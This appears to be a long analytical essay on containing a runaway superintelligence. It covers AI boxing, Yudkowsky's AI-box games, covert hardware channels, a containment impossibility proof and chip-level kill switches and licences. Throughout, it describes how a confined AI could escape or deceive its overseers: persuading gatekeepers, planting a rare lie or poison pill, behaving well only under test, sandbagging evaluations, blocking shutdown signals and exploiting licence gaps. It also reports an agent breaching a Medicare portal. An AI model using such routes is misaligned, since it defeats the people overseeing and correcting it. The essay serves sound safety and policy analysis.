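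Drexler and Jones also disagree about why progress has been slow. Drexler blames the lack of agreement about whether the goal is feasible and how to reach it. Jones told Open Philanthropy that the science is simply hard. If Drexler is right, an AI that produced a convincing design and development plan might speed up the field a great deal, because people would start funding the work. If Jones is right, many more experiments are still needed. Capable AI would probably shorten the work from decades to years, but whether it could do so to weeks depends on how many rounds of experiments are needed, which nobody knows.

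### A check that would come too late

In 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although he thought a well-organised research effort might build them in that time. Nobody mounted that effort, and no nanofactories appeared. Most of the experts Open Philanthropy consulted expected the technology to take longer than he did. They also thought that someone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government developed them in secret. The work with 18 carbon atoms does not indicate that a working shield is near.

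Estimated arrival dates for general AI, by contrast, have quickly moved closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this change, and adds that many people now expect general AI within a decade and a few think it is already here. Drexler (2018) writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that for years people would take discussion of advanced nanotechnology seriously but not discussion of advanced AI, and that this later reversed.

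Without help from AI, nanotechnology will almost certainly develop too slowly to act as a check on runaway AI. AI could make it arrive much sooner, but advanced AI would then already have arrived. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in a burst of AI-driven progress. They see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would like at least some people to develop expertise in it.

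There may be a period when AI can speed up nanotechnology but people can still stop it. Protein-design systems are AI of this kind, since they are useful to nanotechnologists and have no plans of their own. If the period lasted long enough, people could use such tools to build a shield before they needed it. But there would have to be time for all the experiments, and then for building the shield and deploying it worldwide, while AI developers kept improving their systems. The obvious way to gain time is to pause the development of more powerful AI, but a pause that held everywhere for years would already provide the protection the shield was meant to provide.

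## Locking an AI inside an isolated computer

Locking an AI inside an isolated computer, which researchers call AI boxing, avoids the timing problem that defeats nanotechnological shields, because people can build such a computer now. The operators put the AI on a machine with no network connection, lock the room, and let the AI communicate only through a channel they control. Unlike an active shield, this setup only has to keep the AI contained.

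### The box at its strongest

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes how to confine one physically. The computer would sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, with inert gas or a vacuum around it. The AI would get no arms or tools, and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts, so that it couldn't start making things. Builders could surround the cage with high explosives, give a gatekeeper the trigger and bury everything in a concrete bunker. Armstrong trusts the crude measures most, because an AI might hack a sophisticated electronic lock but can't break down a wall without limbs.

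The operators also limit the AI's output. Armstrong suggests allowing only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and resetting the AI after each run so that it cannot pursue certain long-term plans. Restricting its input would help less, because a superintelligence could learn a great deal from the questions themselves, and the operators wouldn't know how much they had revealed.

The protection a narrow channel gives depends on what the AI is trying to send. The table assumes one answer a minute, an AI model that fills one terabyte, and English text that carries about one bit of information per letter.

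| Form of answer | Information per answer | Answers needed for a 1,000-letter argument | Time needed to send out the whole model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1,000 | 15 million years |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 bits | 631 | 9.6 million years |
| A probability to three figures | 10 bits | 100 | 1.5 million years |
| 1,000 letters of English | 1,000 bits | 1 | 15,000 years |

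A narrow channel is therefore extremely good at stopping an AI from copying itself out, but much less good at stopping it from sending out an argument, which would take 631 answers and less than eleven hours. The AI might not need to spell out an argument if its plain answers gradually led people to do what it wanted.

In 2010 a philosopher proposed a version called the "leakproof singularity", which tries to keep information from getting in as well. The AI lives in a simulated world whose laws allow no way out, and people watch it without talking to it. If it knows nothing about people, it can't work out how to persuade them. But the simulation would carry traces of its designers, and observers would be open to influence as soon as they looked. The philosopher concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would, but still recommended the method for early, weaker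 systems. The method would also require building AI in a completely different way, because developers train today's leading models on enormous amounts of human writing.

Armstrong thinks every design should include physical controls, but that they are not enough to make a superintelligence safe. One of his reasons for including them is that a good box closes every way out except through people. He also thinks a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists and nationalists would disagree about what a free AI should do with the world, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

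### A prisoner faster than its guards

Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) called this "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked at home with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner could, over a few years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

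At that ratio, a year for the AI lasts about 32 seconds for its guards. A guard who sleeps for eight hours gives it more than 900 years to plan the next conversation. Vinge called a human-like mind running this fast only "weak superhumanity". He expected the strong kind to differ from us much more deeply, and doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight.

The analogy leaves out two things that help the guards. First, the prisoner has plenty of time to think but gets little new information. If a guard takes a minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for a few new words, and may run out of useful things to work out from the old ones. An AI that had already read most of what people have written would be much less limited by this. Second, the guards can run the machine more slowly or cap the computing it may spend on each question, so the AI has a million-fold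 advantage only if they allow it.

But an AI slowed to human speed would lose much of its value. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. He was writing about rules built into the mind, but slowing down an isolated AI has the same weakness, because it works only as long as nobody else is willing to run the same AI at full speed.

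### An oracle is useful only if people act on its answers

An AI locked inside an isolated computer can still change the world through people who act on its answers. Suppose a hospital asks it to design a drug, which chemists then make and doctors give to patients. If everyone ignores the design, the AI is harmless but useless. Every scheme for isolating an AI falls somewhere between these two cases, and the isolation protects people less as they act on more of the AI's answers.

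Armstrong warns that an oracle could hand over brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off, whatever it did. The concrete and explosives would not prevent either outcome.

The best way around the trade-off is to ask for answers that people can check without trusting the source. If the oracle gives the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check. If it gives a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every line. But most of the answers people really want, such as drugs, policies and machine designs, can go wrong in ways nobody thought to test for.

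Sampling could help with those. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. The operators should choose which answers to check at random, after the AI has replied, so that it can't behave well only on the test questions. If all thousand are right, the operators can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in every thousand of the AI's answers are wrong.

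Checking a random sample of answers would catch an AI that lied often, but a patient one needs to lie only once. If one of a million answers is a trap, a sample of a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, because a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. This depends on the oracles being really different, since copies of one model might well choose the same lie, a common-cause failure.

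### Yudkowsky's role-plays

Boxing schemes usually rely on a person who can refuse to open the box. People often told Yudkowsky that they could easily refuse, since nothing an AI typed could change their minds. He offered to test this in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, with him as the AI and the sceptic as the gatekeeper. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both let him out.

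After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for anyone who wanted to try it. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily, so it doesn't count if the AI player tricks them into typing the right words or gets them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. Neither player may reveal what happened unless the other agrees.

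Yudkowsky's later account, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, describes three more games, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

Five games are far too few to measure how often gatekeepers would release an AI, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five would fit a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. They were volunteers, all facing the same unusually motivated opponent. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he expected readers to decide that the winning argument would never have worked on them. He is probably right about how readers would react,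 but the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the same approach would work on a trained guard.

Other players have had mixed results. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

The rules also make the gatekeeper's job harder than it would be in a real laboratory. One commenter on the losing game said that if a real boxed AI made a good argument, they would think about it overnight and ask other smart people. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told that the week has passed, and may not consult a committee or a friend. A laboratory could require several people to agree before anyone opened the box. But a real superintelligence could take months to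 persuade them, offer cures that worked, and use tricks that the rules forbid.

So the games do little more than show that some confident people will change their minds after two hours with a skilled human arguer. This is still a good reason not to let one person alone decide whether to let the AI out.

### Signals that nobody planned for

Even if the gatekeepers never make a mistake, isolating a computer blocks only the escape routes that the designers knew about or happened to cover. Some experiments with electronic circuits give an idea of how many other routes ordinary hardware contains.

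Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, without simulating it first. Software could rewire the chip, and Thompson used a corner of it with 100 logic cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside parts for measuring time. This was hard because a signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

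A desktop computer began with 50 random designs, loaded each one onto the chip and scored how well it separated the tones. For each new generation, the computer kept the best design unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and mutating the higher-scoring designs. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks.

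Thompson then tested which cells mattered by freezing them at constant values and checking whether performance suffered. Some of the cells he couldn't freeze without hurting performance had no connected path to the output, so they appeared to do nothing on a circuit diagram. He suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25 kHz. The circuits ran on a board Layzell had built, which connected ten transistors through programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating stably, because they were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

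The scoring system had made this possible. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. The radio signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to score as successes. The board's printed tracks served as the aerial.

Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. Some worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. The circuits also failed to oscillate in a simulation that Layzell built to include all the stray electrical effects he expected.

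The search procedure found unplanned connections by trying variations and keeping whatever scored well, without any concept of radio. Security engineers call an unintended route for information a covert channel, and builders can't be sure they have found them all. A superintelligence that understood physics could look for such routes deliberately.

The experiments don't show that a boxed AI would succeed, though. The evolutionary search tested thousands of circuits on real hardware and scored each one, whereas an AI in a well-run box would get little feedback and couldn't rewire its own chip. The circuits were also fragile. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in one type of circuit with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Escaping through a signal is also harder than picking one up, because something outside must receive the AI's message and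 act on it.

Barriers that don't depend on a list of threats are preferable. Distance, for example, weakens almost every kind of signal. A metal room with its own power supply would have cut off the soldering iron and any computers outside, even if its builders had never thought of either.

### A proof that no program can check every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to settle mathematically whether a superintelligent AI can be contained. Its proof is correct but shows less than the title suggests, because the paper uses "containable" in an unusual way. By its definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy is more like a perfect gatekeeper than a wall, because it has to decide correctly,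 for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people.

The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In a simplified version of his argument, if a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The program would run for ever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever". Either prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

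Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out a harmful action.
2. Running T on I hurts nobody, because the computation is isolated from the outside world. The new program therefore causes harm if T stops, and otherwise causes none.
3. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it runs for ever.
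4. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any program and any input. Since no program can do that, no perfect harm checker exists.

For example, T might search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and stop if it finds one. To judge the new program, the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, and mathematicians have worked on that question for centuries.

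To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. Checking everything the machine might do would then be as hard as checking every possible program.

### What the proof leaves possible

The proof shows that no single method works for every program, but it doesn't make any particular program impossible to judge. If a program prints the date and stops, its programmer can prove that it does nothing else.

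Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify the machine that writes the most for every size, but some sizes can be solved individually. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 of the machines with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

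Turing's theorem also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without outside input, it must either stop or repeat itself. An observer could in principle always find out which, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. The obstacle for a real isolated computer is therefore the amount of work required, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of that work a sensible design could avoid.

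The proof does not apply to a checker that is allowed to block some harmless programs, because the definition of "containable" requires the checker to let every harmless program through. If the checker can also return "can't tell", and the operators block every program in that category, it can avoid letting harmful programs through, but it will block some harmless ones too. The simplest such checker blocks everything, so it never lets a harmful program through.

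Software engineers already do something similar when they use only programs they can formally verify. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't be restricted that way. They may well be right, but this is the usefulness trade-off again and doesn't follow from the halting problem. A stronger reply is that nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave, so a strict checker would have to reject every model now in use. The checker could still approve some of their answers, such as formal proofs.

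Most importantly, isolation doesn't require predicting what a machine would do, because concrete stops a harmless machine and a harmful one equally well. The proof even depends on isolation, since step 2 assumes that T can't hurt anyone while it runs inside the computer. If isolation never worked, T might cause harm before it finished, and the checker's answer would no longer reveal whether T stops. The proof rules out only a perfect automatic rule for deciding when to let a machine out.

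Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero. They also note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a catastrophe. They are less sure that this practical safety extends to superintelligence, with good reason. Few apps are designed to fool the program that checks them, whereas a superintelligence could search for exactly the cases that the checker gets wrong. But that danger comes from having a clever opponent, and it would exist even if the halting problem were solvable.

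### The leading models work outside the box

In 2026, the way companies use their best models hardly resembles an isolated Oracle AI. More than a billion people use AI, and the leading models work as agents that carry out tasks by operating software, often over the internet. Much of their commercial value comes from these connections to people and software. A company that moved its best model onto an isolated computer would lose most of its customers to rivals, as we would expect from Vinge's argument about competition.

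In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

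If METR is right, the main protection is that models have limited capabilities, and developers are working to remove those limits. They could still isolate a model once it became dangerous, but by then many businesses and public services might rely on it, in which case Armstrong's worry about an AI that nobody dares to switch off would apply.

A developer gives up much less by isolating a model before release, when it has no customers yet. The developer could keep a new model off the network until researchers had measured what it could do. This would be useful against a model that is dangerous but clumsy. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it was connected, and isolating it for longer would not necessarily expose it.

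## Controls built into AI chips

Controls built into processors, unlike isolating a computer, could cover the AI models that companies run in data centres around the world. Only a few companies can make the chips that the largest AI models need, so changing a handful of designs could eventually affect most of those data centres.

Researchers call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, and engineers already know how to build simple versions. But most people working on them want to control the chips' human owners, such as smugglers, and the same controls may not work on a runaway AI.

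### How a chip could limit its own use

Most designs start with a secret key, a long random number that the manufacturer stores in a protected part of the chip. The owner's software can ask the chip to sign a message with the key but cannot read the key itself. This allows remote attestation, in which a chip proves to someone far away what hardware and software it is running:

1. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number.
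2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together.
4. The inspector checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents an owner from recording one honest reply and sending it again later.

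In a licensing scheme, the chip itself checks each licence using the licensing authority's public key, which can verify licences but not create them. Each licence has an expiry date, and the chip stops or slows down if it doesn't receive a new one in time. The chip needs its own clock, because otherwise its owner could set the date back. Alternatively, the chip can count its calculations and stop after an agreed number.

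Expiring licences have an advantage over an off signal. An AI that controls a data centre's network could block the signal to keep the chips running, but if it blocked new licences, the chips would stop when their current ones expired.

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only if something nearer the server can sign the reply with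 the chip's key.

A chip could also encrypt its fast connections and exchange data only with an approved set of other chips, a restriction similar to the rule Yudkowsky gave his imaginary nanomachines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes encrypted clusters among its options. This would mostly limit training, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, while a finished model needs far fewer chips to run.

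Owners can attack all these controls by opening the chip, so some designs add a sealed enclosure that reacts to tampering. This is a much milder version of the explosive layer in Drexler's sealed laboratory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes between them. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys. It could also blow many microscopic fuses, which would permanently disable the AI chip.

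The guarantee processor can prove a fact about a computation, such as that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the rest. It can also enforce rules. For example, it could stop the chip from running unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. The processor can also encrypt a model before the model leaves the enclosure, which might prevent it from running on anything but other approved devices.

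That last feature would be the most useful against a runaway AI, because a stolen copy would be unreadable on an ordinary chip. But an AI that could communicate freely might get around it by using its own answers to train a new model elsewhere.

### A kill switch on every device

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, had already proposed a plan aimed directly at superintelligence. They assumed it could rewrite any software, steal any key that an ordinary processor could read, and hide on every device, including network cards and old thumb drives. They therefore wanted every device to have hardware that would respond to a signal to remove one AI system or all of them.

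Wittkotter and Yampolskiy mainly targeted the AI's memory. They thought cutting the power would achieve little, because the AI could restart from a hard drive. Users would first regain control of each device, then protect it from reinfection, then erase the AI's files or make them inaccessible. "Key-safes" would keep encryption keys away from the main processor. Separate "watchdog" processors between the main processor and the storage drives would block any program they did not recognise from loading. A dead man's switch would still operate if an AI killed or bribed the people in charge of it.

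The paper also proposes shelters where co-operative AI systems could leave backups, so that hidden systems would have a reason to give themselves up. This would work only if a hidden system cared about its own survival and trusted people to keep their promise.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's design is one of the few that account for how many places an AI could hide, but covering all of them makes it nearly impossible to carry out. Every country would have to require the hardware, and the two want governments to be able to destroy any device without it in an emergency. Attackers would also have a very strong reason to try to forge a signal that reaches every device in the world.

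### Buterin's soft pause

In January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a much narrower safeguard: the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. In his essay *d/acc: one year later*, he called this a "soft pause" and saw it as a fallback in case making people legally liable for AI's harms was not enough.

Buterin suggested putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware that would let the hardware keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could not stop a rival's hardware and keep their own running.

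The soft pause would be much better at delaying the next AI than at stopping one that had already escaped. A training run that normally takes three months would take 30 months on a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years on a hundredth. But running a finished AI takes much less computing power than training one, so many copies could keep working on whatever remained. Buterin also exempted consumer devices, because he did not want kill switches in people's laptops.

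Simpler controls could come sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences and fixed sets of linked chips alongside FlexHEG, partly to reduce risks in the near term.

### Smugglers, governments and runaway AI

Stopping smuggling, enforcing agreements between states and shutting down a runaway AI are separate aims that involve different opponents. A chip control can succeed at one while doing very little for another, but people often discuss these controls as if one mechanism could do all three.

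Preventing smuggling is the use of chip controls with the most political support. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and dealers get round the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also recommends that states track chips to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the American Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said he wanted to keep the chips from the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

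FlexHEG is mainly for agreements between governments. Two rivals might both want to limit dangerous training runs, but neither will hold back unless it can check that the other is doing the same, and neither wants inspectors reading its secrets. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, such an agreement is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the resulting race, the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

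Those numbers go together because, by a rough calculation, a government would gain almost nothing by breaking the agreement. If losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the value of keeping it. But this calculation is about governments, which can weigh a gamble against something they already have. A runaway AI is not a party to the agreement and may have nothing to lose by breaking it.

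| Aim | Opponent | What the control has to do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop smuggling | A dealer or buyer | Reveal that a chip has moved | Chip Security Act |
| Enforce agreements between states | A government or developer | Reveal or block forbidden training | FlexHEG |
| Stop a runaway AI | The AI and any human helpers | Deny it every chip it could use | Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's kill switch |

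Petrie and colleagues discuss loss of control, but their remedy is to slow the race that might produce a runaway AI. For instance, the devices could stop training if a model passed a capability threshold. They worry that a developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on the test. They also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This is sensible protection for the owners, but it also prevents governments from using the fuses to destroy the chips that a runaway AI runs on.

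A location check is even less effective in that situation, because an AI running on licensed chips in a registered data centre would pass every check.

### What an AI could do before its licence expired

An expiring licence is the most plausible of these controls against a runaway AI, but it doesn't stop the chips until it runs out. Suppose every chip has a seven-day licence, and the authority discovers the danger just after the latest renewal. It refuses to renew again, but the chips keep running for a week. In that time, each copy of an AI that works at 50 times human speed would do 7 × 50, or 350, person-days of work. A thousand copies would do about 960 person-years of work.

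| Licence length | Work by one copy | Work by 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 4,500 person-days | About 12,300 person-years |
| 7 days | 350 person-days | About 960 person-years |
| 1 day | 50 person-days | About 137 person-years |
| 1 hour | 2 person-days | About 6 person-years |

On average the gap would be half as long, because the discovery could come at any point in the week. The AI would also slow down whenever it had to wait for a person, a delivery or an experiment. But in that time it would only have to reach chips that need no licence, or persuade someone to renew its existing licences. The countdown also starts only once the authority has noticed the problem and decided to act, which could take much longer than a week.

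Shorter licences reduce the gap but make the system fragile. With a one-hour licence, an hour-long failure of the authority's servers could shut down every AI chip that depended on them, including those in hospitals. FlexHEG would let the people in charge shorten the licence period when a situation became more dangerous. They would have to do this early, because an AI that controlled the network could block the new instruction, and the chips would then run until the old deadline.

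Expiry also has the same drawback as Turing's switch. It leaves the AI's files intact, so the AI could start again once the licences were renewed.

### Ways the controls could fail

The most obvious weakness is that the chips already in use lack these controls. Even if every new AI chip had a control from tomorrow, and the world's AI computing power doubled each year, the old chips would provide an eighth of it after three years, assuming that nobody retired any. Their share would fall below 10 percent after about four years, making Buterin's 90 percent cut possible, and below one percent after about seven, making his 99 percent cut possible.

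The old chips matter more than those percentages suggest. Together they would still have as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world today, which is enough to train and run today's best models. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the models that need the most computing, and that determined groups will always find some chips outside the system. Fewer old chips would remain if they wore out or governments bought them back. Hendrycks and colleagues class adding location checks to firmware as a well-defined technical problem, but consider it much harder to verify that owners have taken obsolete chips out of service.

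The next weakness is that owners have physical access to the chips. They can take as long as they like and ruin several chips while learning how to open one. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors that manufacturers considered secure, and in 2025 academic teams defeated protections on widely used server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who extracts a chip's key could defeat a location check. They propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

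A runaway AI would need robots or human accomplices to attack a chip physically, so such an attack would be harder for it than for a government with a laboratory. It could much more easily attack a flaw reachable through software, and every chip of the same design would share that flaw. This is the common-cause failure that would have brought down Drexler's bridge. The manufacturer can repair flaws in firmware through regular updates, but can't always repair flaws in the circuits. However, someone who took control of the update system could send a harmful update to every chip at once.

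An attacker could also target the signers. Requiring signatures from all three of Buterin's bodies makes it very hard to keep the chips running against the signers' wishes, but fairly easy to stop the chips by accident. Suppose each body has a one percent chance each year of having its signing key stolen, and the risks are independent. A thief would then obtain all three keys about once in a million years. But the world's AI hardware stops if any one body fails to sign, so if each also has a one percent chance of being unable to sign in a given year, a worldwide shutdown would happen about once every 34 years.

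An AI might not need the keys, because the bodies would sign every week unless they saw a reason not to. It could hide the reason, or persuade all three that a shutdown would do more harm than good. Governments and businesses that relied on AI would probably make the same argument.

AI could also help design the controls. Petrie and colleagues imagine having the latest software-engineering AI systems develop the verification methods, while other AI systems use at least as much computing power to check the work. This might save years, but versions of one model could all miss the same flaw, or leave it there on purpose.

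Wittkotter and Yampolskiy worried that an AI might hide a backdoor in a processor's design, and wanted to publish the designs so that many experts could examine them. Publication would help, but the experts would also have to know that the factory had followed the published design. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking some finished components apart to check. That could catch a change made to every chip but might miss one made to only a few.

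### Why an imperfect control could still be worth having

Defenders of these controls mostly accept that a determined opponent could beat them, but argue that delay and better information are still useful. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible price. It also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

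That argument is persuasive for smuggling, because a smuggler who gets a few hundred chips past the checks has not defeated the whole policy. Agreements between states can also tolerate some error, because inspectors, spies and whistleblowers could catch violations that the chip controls don't detect, and a government thinking of cheating would have to deceive them all. There is less room for error with an escaped AI, which might need only one group of uncontrolled chips to survive.

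Still, an AI confined to a few old chips would think more slowly and run fewer copies of itself, giving people more time to find it. Buterin argued that a year in which the whole world treated the problem as an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He may be right about how hard people can work in a crisis, but they would need some idea of what to work on.

The controls would have to exist before that crisis. Petrie and colleagues expect a highly secure version of FlexHEG to take several years to develop, and concede that this may be too slow. They suggest starting with locks, seals, cameras and the attestation features that some chips already have.

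### Nvidia's objection

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. Schneier (2025) reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, and a few days later published a post with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

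Nvidia argued that a built-in switch is itself a vulnerability. Hackers and hostile governments would look for a way to operate it, and if any of them succeeded, every chip with the switch could be affected. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this argument, since few foreign customers want a computer that the US government can turn off, but the security argument does not depend on the company's motives.

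Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that any tracking system would become a security weakness, and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. According to a fact sheet from supporters of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's own terms rule out reading it as a requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The objection is weak against a location check, because someone who breaks it learns roughly where a chip is but can't turn the chip off. It is much stronger against licences and kill switches, where a single failure could stop a large part of the economy. FlexHEG's supporters would publish the whole design and require several states to approve any rule, which removes the secrecy that makes a backdoor objectionable. But the switch would still exist, and an AI that could threaten to trigger a worldwide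 shutdown would gain leverage from a device meant to restrain it.

The bill includes no means of stopping a chip. This reassures people enough to make the bill acceptable, but it also makes the bill nearly useless against a runaway AI.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill. It had not become law by early December 2026, but supporters hoped to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

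The version the House committee passed is fairly loose. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that timed signals are only one of about four ways to satisfy it, and that periodic audits are another. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first.

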